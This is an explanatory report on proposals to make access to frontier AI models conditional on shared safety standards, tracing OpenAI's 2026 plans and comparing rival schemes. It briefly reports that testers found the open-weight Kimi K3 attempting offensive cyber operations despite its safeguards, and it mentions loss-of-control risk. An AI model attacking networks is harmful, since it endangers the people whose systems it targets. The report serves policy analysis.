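# Shared AI safety standards as a condition of access to frontier models

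## What does access to a frontier model mean, and who controls it now?

Conditional access to frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which a country or company may use the most capable AI models only while it meets agreed safety standards. Aviation and nuclear energy have long had similar arrangements, which offer a benefit in exchange for compliance. In AI, the idea came to prominence in mid-2026, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a US-led international forum to set such standards. How much such an arrangement could achieve depends first on what access consists of, who can grant it, and whether anyone can take it back.

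### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, draft contracts and look for security holes in code, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. The term "frontier" is relative, and a model that led the field two years ago no longer counts, so any rule about frontier models needs a test for identifying them. The US test is based on hacking ability. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a "covered frontier model" is one that crosses a classified threshold of cyber capability, and that the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it.

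Roughly five laboratories build frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the best publicly available model at the beginning of December 2026, with a score of 368 on an index for comparing models over time. OpenAI and Google are the other leading American developers. The public ranking leaves out models these companies have built but not yet released. By May 2026 the US government's testing centre had already examined unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

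### Three ways to have a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs are good. To answer a question, a computer converts the question into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and converts the result into words. Whoever holds the file can do this without the developer. Amazon's model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up a little over a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model at a useful speed, however, requires a server full of specialised chips.

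Most people use a frontier model through its developer's servers, either in a chat window or through software that sends requests over the internet, and the weights never leave those servers. The developer can close an account, refuse customers from a given country, limit how much anyone uses, or retire the model, and any of these can take effect within minutes. A government with authority over the developer can order it to do the same. This is the only form of access that a supplier can reliably withdraw, so an agreement that makes access conditional has to rely mainly on it. The risk of withdrawal is also why a customer might give something in return for a promise that the supply will continue.

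A second possibility is a privately held copy, where the developer gives the weights to a party it has chosen, such as a cloud company that will run the model for its own customers or a government agency that wants it on a network with no outside connection. A contract sets out what the holder may do with the copy and when to delete it. In a dispute, the developer can stop sending updates and go to court, but it cannot remove the weights from the holder's machines or easily verify that every copy has been deleted. The developer may therefore have a right to withdraw access but be unable to enforce it, especially if the holder is a foreign state that no court can compel. The developer has similarly little control over a thief who has copied the weights, and has no contract to enforce.

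Lastly, a developer can publish the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes such models as "available for anyone to download, run, and build on". Users without the chips can rent them, or pay a hosting firm that runs the model without the original developer's involvement. The developer may later remove the file from its own site, but existing copies remain, along with any faults in them. In July 2026 the American and British government testing institutes examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations; the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted the finding in a letter to the US Commerce Secretary. If Kimi K3 had existed only on Moonshot's servers, Moonshot could have repaired it or switched it off for everyone. Because the weights were public, Moonshot could only publish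 a better version and hope that people would switch to it.

### How far the open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the frontier. Raschka measured the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model, one whose developer keeps the weights, first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags change daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then.

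Estimates of the lag depend on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. In hacking, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks made some time after January 2025, found a lag of roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The results probably differ because public questions end up in the training data, or because developers tune their models to them. If so, public tests somewhat understate the lag.

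None of these measures shows a gap of years, and the gap in scores used to be much wider. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was within 1.5 points of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship.

The lag limits how much leverage anyone can gain by making access conditional. A country shut out of the best American models can still get, without conditions, roughly the capabilities those models had at the end of the summer, provided it can find the chips. Developers can withhold only their lead of a few months and whatever they have not yet released. That may matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast, but rather little to a hospital or tax office that would be content with a model a few months old.

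### Standards, licences, certificates and treaties

People discussing AI rules tend to conflate several kinds of instrument, which differ in whom they bind and in the consequences of breaking them.

A technical standard is a written requirement on how to do something, such as test a model for hacking ability or guard its weights against theft. By itself it binds nobody, and a company that ignores it risks only its reputation. It gains force when a law or contract requires it or a large customer insists on it. It also has to be public. In early August 2026 the White House finalised voluntary tests of the hacking ability of the most advanced American models (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). More than a month later it had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).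 Outsiders therefore could not judge whether a model had met it.

A licence is a government's permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The government can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it, and a company that goes ahead regardless faces fines or prosecution. The United States has no formal licence for AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the executive order of June 2026 expressly disclaims any intent to create one. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the MONITOR Act, would create one by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the present arrangement may be less voluntary than its wording suggests.

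Many laws bind developers without requiring a licence. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws that, as OpenAI (2026) describes them, centre on public reporting, whistleblower protection and accountability for developers that neglect their duties. A developer can be penalised for breaking such a law, but it needs nobody's permission to release a model. Even a compulsory test need not amount to a licence. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework, a government body would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic's rival plan, modelled on the US aviation regulator, would let the government stop or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology, which compares the two plans,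 rightly calls them sharply different answers.

Certification is a formal finding, usually by an outside assessor, that a company meets a standard. The company typically requests it and agrees to be inspected. If the company stops meeting the standard, even without committing a crime, the assessor suspends or withdraws the certificate, and the company loses whatever depended on it, such as a contract, an insurance policy or, under conditional access, the use of a model. A country can also be certified, on a finding that its system of AI regulation is adequate. This is called jurisdictional certification, and it spares the assessor from examining every company in the country. Frontier AI does not yet have a certification system. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no body of certified assessors, although Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given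 frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

A treaty binds states, and it usually binds a company only after the company's government has written the obligation into domestic law. No police force enforces treaties. If a state breaks one, the other parties can protest, go to a tribunal if they have agreed on one, or withhold their own side of the deal. When the deal is over access to models, the obvious sanction is to withdraw that access. This is possible if the offender uses a model through an account, which the provider can close, but not if the offender has already downloaded the model.

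### The public testing bodies

The US body closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, chiefly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons. Developers take part under voluntary agreements and often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without those limits. CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations by May 2026.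 Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would be hard to reconcile with testing models on those governments' behalf.

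CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) belong to a network founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea; China is not a member. The network aims to improve evaluations and make them easier to compare. In 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that guidance on how to choose a benchmark, score results so that two laboratories can compare them, and draw out a model's full ability. This technical standard is purely advisory. The network does not license or certify anyone, and it has no say in who may use a model.

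### The bargain in one example

For now, developers mostly decide who gets access to frontier models. For example, a company in a country with no frontier developer might make software that helps hospitals plan treatment by sending requests to an American model. The company buys this service like any other customer. The developer may change the terms, retire the model or, if the US government tells it to, cut off the whole country. Neither the company nor its government has much claim to better treatment.

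Under conditional access, the country would first write the common safety standards into its own law and appoint a regulator to apply them. An auditor would then check who can log in at the company, what records it keeps of how people use the model, and whether it reports accidents. A company that passed would receive a certificate giving it dependable access to the newest models, on stated terms and without interruption while the certificate remained valid. If a later audit found outsiders using the company's account to break into other people's networks, the auditor would suspend the certificate, and the company would lose access until it fixed the problem. Its competitors would keep their access. If the country repealed its rules, every company in it would lose access, including the careful ones.

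## What did Altman propose, and how has the proposal changed?

The hospital example applies a plan that Sam Altman published in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. OpenAI had already backed an international body before then, and it has since made different proposals. The United States would lead under most of them. In May, OpenAI proposed including China as a member, but by June it was speaking only of democracies. The idea of granting access in return for compliance dates from the summer of 2026, and OpenAI seems to have dropped it by September.

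### May: a body that includes China

OpenAI called for an international AI agency as early as 2023 and returned to the idea on 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he thought the US could use its lead in AI to create such a body.

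According to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the body might develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It might also give the two rival powers a place to talk when relations were bad. None of this involves supplying or withholding models. A government would have joined to get the information and a say in the benchmarks.

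In its June blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argued for American leadership on the grounds that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which no private company can replicate. This is a good argument for having the US government test models, but a weaker one for letting the US lead a body that writes rules for other countries, because the government best able to test models may not be an impartial chair.

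### June: the lunch at Evian

Access had become a pressing issue by the time Altman took the idea to heads of government. In the week before the G7 summit, the Trump administration had shut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, citing security concerns, which showed customers abroad how quickly the US government could cut them off.

On 17 June the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the AI companies at Évian-les-Bains. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman spoke first among the executives, and that the discussion turned to his idea of an international forum, potentially led by the US. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the financial crisis and which he once chaired. The board's recommendations have no legal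 force, and its members carry them out through their own regulators.

The press did not attend the lunch, but Axios' *New global order* quotes some of what Altman told the leaders. He wanted the forum to set globally accepted testing standards, provide expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations". He urged governments not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his own. He also said that OpenAI was an American company and would be governed by American law, while respecting the sovereignty of the democracies in the room. Those two commitments can conflict, because a company under American law has to obey an American order to cut off its foreign customers, as Anthropic had done the week before.

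Altman, as quoted, set no condition on access. Lehane later told reporters that the countries and companies present had come together around the idea of a forum in which "the different democratic countries" could work towards standards. He said the hope was that these standards would be a way of "helping to ensure ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". In this version the standards protect the customer, because a government that met them would have an argument against being cut off. Lehane did not say what would happen to a government that failed to meet them.

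Altman did not define "democratic countries," but the phrase would exclude China, which OpenAI had wanted as a member five weeks earlier. The guest list for the lunch was broader than the phrase implies. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who sat next to Altman, leads Egypt, which the usual indexes of democracy class as authoritarian.

### July: access for those who follow the rules

Two weeks later Altman published an article with a fuller design. The forum still had three functions, and he described the first two, standards and impartial analysis, in nearly the same words as at Evian. The third was new. The forum would be a body that "makes the technology available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", rather than just a venue for cooperation (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026).

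Altman (2026) described separate requirements for countries and companies in *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the full article, published in Arabic by the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. A country would join the forum by following the rules the forum had approved. Companies in member countries would undergo regular audits and certification, and those that passed would have smooth, reliable access to advanced systems. A company in a non-member country would apparently be unable to qualify, however careful it was. Altman explained how a country would join, but not how the forum would suspend or expel one.

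The forum would include government representatives, independent technical experts and others. Altman thought the countries at the G7 summit might be ideal to start with, because he had found real interest in the idea there. His precedents were aviation safety, international financial rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded early in the Cold War. He took the IAEA as evidence that rival powers can cooperate on a dangerous technology even when they distrust each other.

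Altman presented the arrangement as an exchange. Every country deserves access to the technology, he argued, but the whole world has an interest in everyone keeping to the standards, because misuse by any one party could do great damage. Without global standards, the only option left would be severe restrictions, perhaps imposed by each country on its own. Conditional access is more open than such restrictions, of which the American order of June was a recent example, but it looks like a new restriction to a country that can already buy what it wants.

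Altman also intended the forum to restrain the companies that build frontier models. He described it as a possible "governance mechanism over the labs", which would help keep business competition from pushing them into a reckless race. Offering access to models would do little to achieve this. A country without a frontier developer may change its laws to secure a reliable supply of models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have their own, so the promise of access gives them no reason to slow down. The forum's auditors might well examine these companies too, since they are based in a member country, but passing would only earn them access they already had. Restraining them would take some other power, most obviously American law, and Altman did not say in the article where the forum would get it.

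The proposal also did not say how the forum would gain control over access. As Altman described it, the forum would own no models, so it could supply or refuse them only if the developers agreed to follow its decisions or the US government ordered them to. Altman promised the technology to those who follow the rules, but he did not say that nobody else could have it. His wording would allow a forum that guaranteed supply to its members and left everyone else to buy on the open market. Countries would have much less reason to join such a forum, because non-members would lose only the guarantee.

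SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant but see little of how a company trains a model. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution advised the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, repeated the access clause from the newspaper article in full on OpenAI's website on 15 July. He wrote that American states would pass matching safety laws, as California, New York and Illinois had begun to do. Congress would turn these into a national standard, which would then be the foundation for the international one. He called national legislation "critical" for a US-led framework. Under this plan, American legislators would already have written much of the first draft of the international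 rules by the time later members joined.

Lehane described the whole framework as democratic and wrote about getting the most capable models to allies and trusted partners. He did not mention China. Under the proposal as it stood in mid-July, the United States would lead, democracies would join, and those that followed the rules would get access.

### September: standards without a reward

OpenAI's next statements were more about the risk that developers would lose control of their own systems. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out four aims in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*: mandatory federal safety rules, more state laws in the meantime, voluntary standards agreed among the frontier laboratories, and "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and keeping humans in control. The international approaches would also cover when development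 should slow down or stop. He mentioned neither the forum nor access as a reward for compliance.

Altman wrote that models developed around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the current frontier and become widely available. He drew no conclusion about access from this, but the prediction poses a problem for the July plan, which relied on countries wanting access enough to accept the standards.

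Six days later OpenAI announced that it was working with other big AI companies on the third of these aims. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. This project was separate from the forum, since it started from an agreement among companies, while the forum's members were to be countries.

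The international plan followed on 21 September, in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company again asked the United States to lead, this time in working with other countries to develop technical standards for frontier models. A particular concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The standards would cover how to measure that progress, when humans must review it, and how to report incidents.

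Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI suggested building on existing AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Britain. Standards would be set through CAISI, the American testing centre, and national industry bodies. These organisations would consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and the standards should not favour any particular company, country or business model. The plan would give CAISI a large role for a small office. The list of institutes does not include China, though OpenAI's reported words do not exclude it from adopting the standards.

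OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would choose whether and how to write them into its own law. OpenAI compared this with aviation and financial stability, where governments work from common technical rules but keep their own legal powers.

Taken alone, these sentences do not rule out conditional access. OpenAI could reject licences, which control whether a developer may release a model, and keep access conditions, which control whether a customer may use one. Leaving each government to decide whether to adopt the standards is also compatible with denying access to countries that refuse.

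The September paper no longer links the standards to access. Under the July plan, a country would join by following the rules, its companies would obtain certificates, and the certificates would secure access. The September passage on legal status attaches no benefit to adopting the standards and no penalty to ignoring them. The paper's headings cover recursive self-improvement, a mechanism for complementary national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting, and American leadership, but not access. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dropped the condition, although a company can leave an idea out of one paper without abandoning it. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the July plan or explained the difference.

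OpenAI still supported binding rules in general, since Lehane had asked Congress for mandatory ones less than two weeks earlier. It wanted national law to impose the requirements, with the international standards as a common technical reference. This is much closer to Carney's Financial Stability Board than to the membership scheme in the July article.

The change would matter a good deal to the hospital software company. Under the September plan, its government might still find the standards useful for comparing test results and learning of incidents elsewhere. But adopting them would not strengthen the company's claim to model access or protect it if Washington ordered the developer to close its account.

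### The Security Council

Two days after the paper appeared, Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, notes that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The other speakers from outside government were the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

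Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what he asked of governments: common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for warning one another about new vulnerabilities. The list does not include access to models, which the earlier proposal offered as a reward for compliance. According to Stanciuc, he wanted the standards to let countries compare evidence and verify compliance.

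He also said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose their worldview on everyone else. The July plan would be in tension with that principle if one government controlled who received the models.

Governments responded very differently. The United States rejected international controls on AI (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) describes the countries' positions in more detail. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office and spoke for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The French foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together within the United Nations and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. China's ambassador called for solidarity and for equal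 attention to development and security.

Britain's foreign secretary said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent, and that AI's great benefits would come only with regulation. Russia's deputy representative wanted each state to choose its own controls and any international dialogue to proceed by consensus between governments.

None of the five, in that account, endorsed a US-led forum. The American answer was the most damaging to Altman's plan, because every version that specified a leader had chosen the United States. Washington could still support what OpenAI had proposed two days earlier without contradicting itself, since voluntary technical standards that each government may adopt or ignore are hardly international controls. The July forum would be much harder to reconcile with the American position, because it was meant to govern American laboratories.

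France and China might have welcomed common rules, but both spoke of shared or global governance, which is different from a US-led club of democracies. France specifically mentioned the United Nations. Russia insisted on national control, which resembles the September paper's deference to national law, but it also demanded consensus, which would give any participant a veto.

### October to December

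Altman has since spoken of two further kinds of agreement. The first is between the United States and China. In an interview recorded on 11 September and published on 5 October, he told Vanity Fair that the two countries could agree on shared safety standards, with a way to check that each side complied. *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called this "an incredible step" and thought they could do it. China was again a possible partner, as it had been in May, but now in a deal between two governments. In Stan's account, each side would get the other's compliance, and access to American models is not part of the deal.

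In a second interview, recorded on 2 October, Altman discussed an accord on superintelligence that Trump had signed with AI executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The interviewer described it as an agreement for the companies to regulate themselves. Altman called it a good start and "much better than nothing", but conceded that in some sense it "has no real power". He expected it to work through social pressure, because people could point to it when a company misbehaved. He said more would be needed over time.

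The second kind of agreement would be among laboratories. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues shared rules are needed to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

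This proposal makes the July plan's idea about commercial racing more definite by adding thresholds and putting the burden of proof on the developer. But the parties would be laboratories, whereas in July Altman had wanted a forum with government representatives to oversee them. Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. In July Altman had outlined an answer to the last two questions for companies that use frontier models, whose access would depend on the result of an audit.

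## What other international AI agencies have been proposed?

Three years before Altman's article, a group of researchers worked out how governments could tie trade in AI to safety rules. Others have since proposed coalitions of allies, international inspectors, scientific panels and a halt to the most dangerous research. The plans are easiest to compare by whom they bind, what they require, what they withhold from those who refuse, and who checks compliance.

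### Certifying countries

The earlier proposal most like Altman's plan is jurisdictional certification, which Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) described in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Governments would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to judge how well each country regulates AI, while each country's own officials would oversee individual companies. The scheme covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as war or intelligence. The authors started with civilian AI because private companies were building most of the leading models, and because arms control is slow and often fails.

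Countries with advanced AI industries would first set up regulators and help other countries build matching ones. The IAIO would then agree minimum standards with these regulators. The standards would deal mainly with threats to public safety, where governments have the most in common, and each country could still set its own rules on matters such as privacy. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Assessors would look at results as well as statutes, much like the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering.

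The paper also sketched what the national laws might contain. A developer would need a licence for any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and compliance record. The operator of a large data centre, say one with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need a licence too, and would have to report its chip purchases and refuse unlicensed developers. A regulator could therefore learn of a training run from the data centre even if the developer didn't report it.

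National regulators would inspect the companies, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. A country too small to run its own agency could ask the IAIO to examine its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself. This arrangement is meant to protect trade secrets, because an international inspector who learned how a laboratory trains its models might pass the method to a rival state. Under this plan, for example, American officials would visit American laboratories, and the IAIO would see only how those officials did their job.

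Trager and colleagues concede that writing standards could still leak secrets. If a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the licensing threshold would be far too high. The IAIO could not know this unless somebody disclosed the discovery, which the company and its government would both prefer to hide. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new standard without explaining why, though they admit that other countries would find such a recommendation less convincing.

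### How members would enforce the certificates

The IAIO could not punish anyone itself, so its members would enforce its decisions through their own trade laws, beginning with imports. A member would admit AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. The rule would also cover AI that manufacturers used to develop other goods. If China had no certificate, for example, a German carmaker that designed a gearbox using a Chinese model could lose the right to sell cars with that gearbox in the United States.

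Members could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries. A certificate would be necessary but would not guarantee supply, since a government might still refuse for its own reasons. Members would tell one another about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut each other, so that a country turned down by one supplier could not simply go to another.

The proposal also has a stronger version, in which a country must apply these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. A country that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses some trade, so each government would rather leave the punishment to others. Under the stronger version, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. The restrictions would then stay in force unless members changed the rules. But such an agreement would be harder to start, and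 if one large market left, others could follow.

The import rule gives this plan leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Altman's lacks, because all three want foreign customers and could lose them if the United States had no certificate. But few governments seem likely to enforce the rule against the United States, since that would deprive their own companies of the best models available. The rule would work better against a middling AI power that needs its foreign customers more than they need its models.

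It would also be difficult to apply. The authors recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods, and customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a gearbox which model helped to design it. Manufacturers could keep records, but a dishonest one could run an open-weight model on its own computers and leave no trace that anyone else could find.

Trade law raises a related problem. Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions appear compatible with World Trade Organization rules, which allow exceptions for safety and national security. But they note that those exceptions usually concern the product itself and only arguably extend to how it was made. A sound gearbox is no more dangerous because an uncertified model helped design it, so restrictions on AI systems would be easier to justify under these exceptions than restrictions on ordinary goods.

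The proposal does not settle who should run the IAIO, which could be part of the United Nations, an independent non-profit, or a partnership of governments, companies and civil society. It suggests reserving some board seats for whichever countries have the most advanced AI industries at the time, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, while giving other countries a voice. A leading state could also assess foreign regulators itself where it had technical knowledge it would not share. That might reassure the American government, but a certificate would be less useful to its holder if that government could disregard it.

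They also considered a club of like-minded countries, which could start sooner and share secrets more readily but would have less legitimacy among those left out. Altman's forum would be such a club, at least at first. Trager and colleagues were willing to start with a small group, as long as it intended to admit others.

### Coalitions that share chips

Two American plans would rely on the supply of AI chips. O'Keefe (2024) named his proposal *Chips for Peace* after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about the technology's peaceful uses and dangers. O'Keefe wants the United States and its democratic allies to do the same with AI. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise get few of them. They would also work together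 to stop outsiders from undermining these efforts, for example through export controls.

National regulators would do most of the checking, as in Trager and colleagues' plan. But O'Keefe's coalition is narrower and relies more on what its members can supply than on what they might refuse to buy. Very few countries can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so a small coalition could have a lot of influence, at least over countries that want to build models or run them on a large scale.

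Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader alliance on 10 June 2026, three weeks before Altman's article. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would start with countries that already share its values and gradually admit others willing to meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

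Members of the coalition would have to coordinate their safety rules, reject the use of AI for repression, defend one another, share intelligence and work together on unemployment caused by AI. These commitments go far beyond safety. A government might be willing to test models for their ability to help make biological weapons but unwilling to join a military bloc or accept limits on its police. Amodei also sees the coalition partly as a way for democracies to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Those regimes might reasonably doubt that meeting its safety standards would be enough to get them the chips.

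Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and Amodei does not propose a central inspectorate. For the United States, he sets out Anthropic's aviation-style plan, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need outside testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

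Anthropic (2026) spelled out the system in a legislative framework that it published with the essay. A developer that complied could still be held liable under state law. The framework applies to developers under American jurisdiction. A foreign government would come under similar rules only if it joined the coalition and passed its own laws, and the supply of chips would be one reason to do so.

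### A standards body backed by the American market

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is a third plan from the head of a leading laboratory. It proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the federally supervised brokerage regulator that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also looked to in September. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

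The body would bind companies, wherever they were based. It would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, and would exempt anything that scored lower, including most work by start-ups and universities. Unlike a threshold based on computation, this would cover a model that performed well even if its developer had used little computation to train it. But the body could identify frontier models only after somebody had built and tested them, when it might be too late to prevent a theft or an accident during training.

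Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The standards body would run the tests with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. It would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not tune their models to them. If the dangers grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

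Under the later, compulsory version of Hassabis's proposal, a developer that refused to submit to American approval would lose the American market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that he gives foreign companies no other reason to comply. That may be enough for a company that earns much of its income in the United States, but a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights has less to lose. The US government could forbid American hosting firms to run the model, but people elsewhere would keep using it.

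The idea quickly found support in the industry. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of Block and Box among its backers. The plan has only a small international component. Hassabis hopes that the American body will be a starting point for shared standards and that everyone will have access to the benefits of AI, but he does not make that access depend on a country's compliance.

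Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all wanted to regulate only the small class of models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm, but disagreed about whether the government should have the final say. Amodei would let it block releases from the start. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body, which would be easier to set up but would leave the public relying on companies' goodwill in the meantime.

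### Inspection and prohibition

In *Governance of superintelligence*, an earlier OpenAI plan published in May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards, and limit how widely they deployed a model. It might detect large projects by tracking their use of computing power and electricity. The plan did not offer countries anything in return for joining.

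OpenAI's leaders expected companies to begin following such rules voluntarily and governments to adopt them later. They also wanted the leading projects to coordinate. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* lists this as the first of their three starting points. One option was to agree on a limit to how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year, similar to the limits that Altman and Brockman later proposed in November 2026. But they did not explain why a government that disliked the authority would let its inspectors in.

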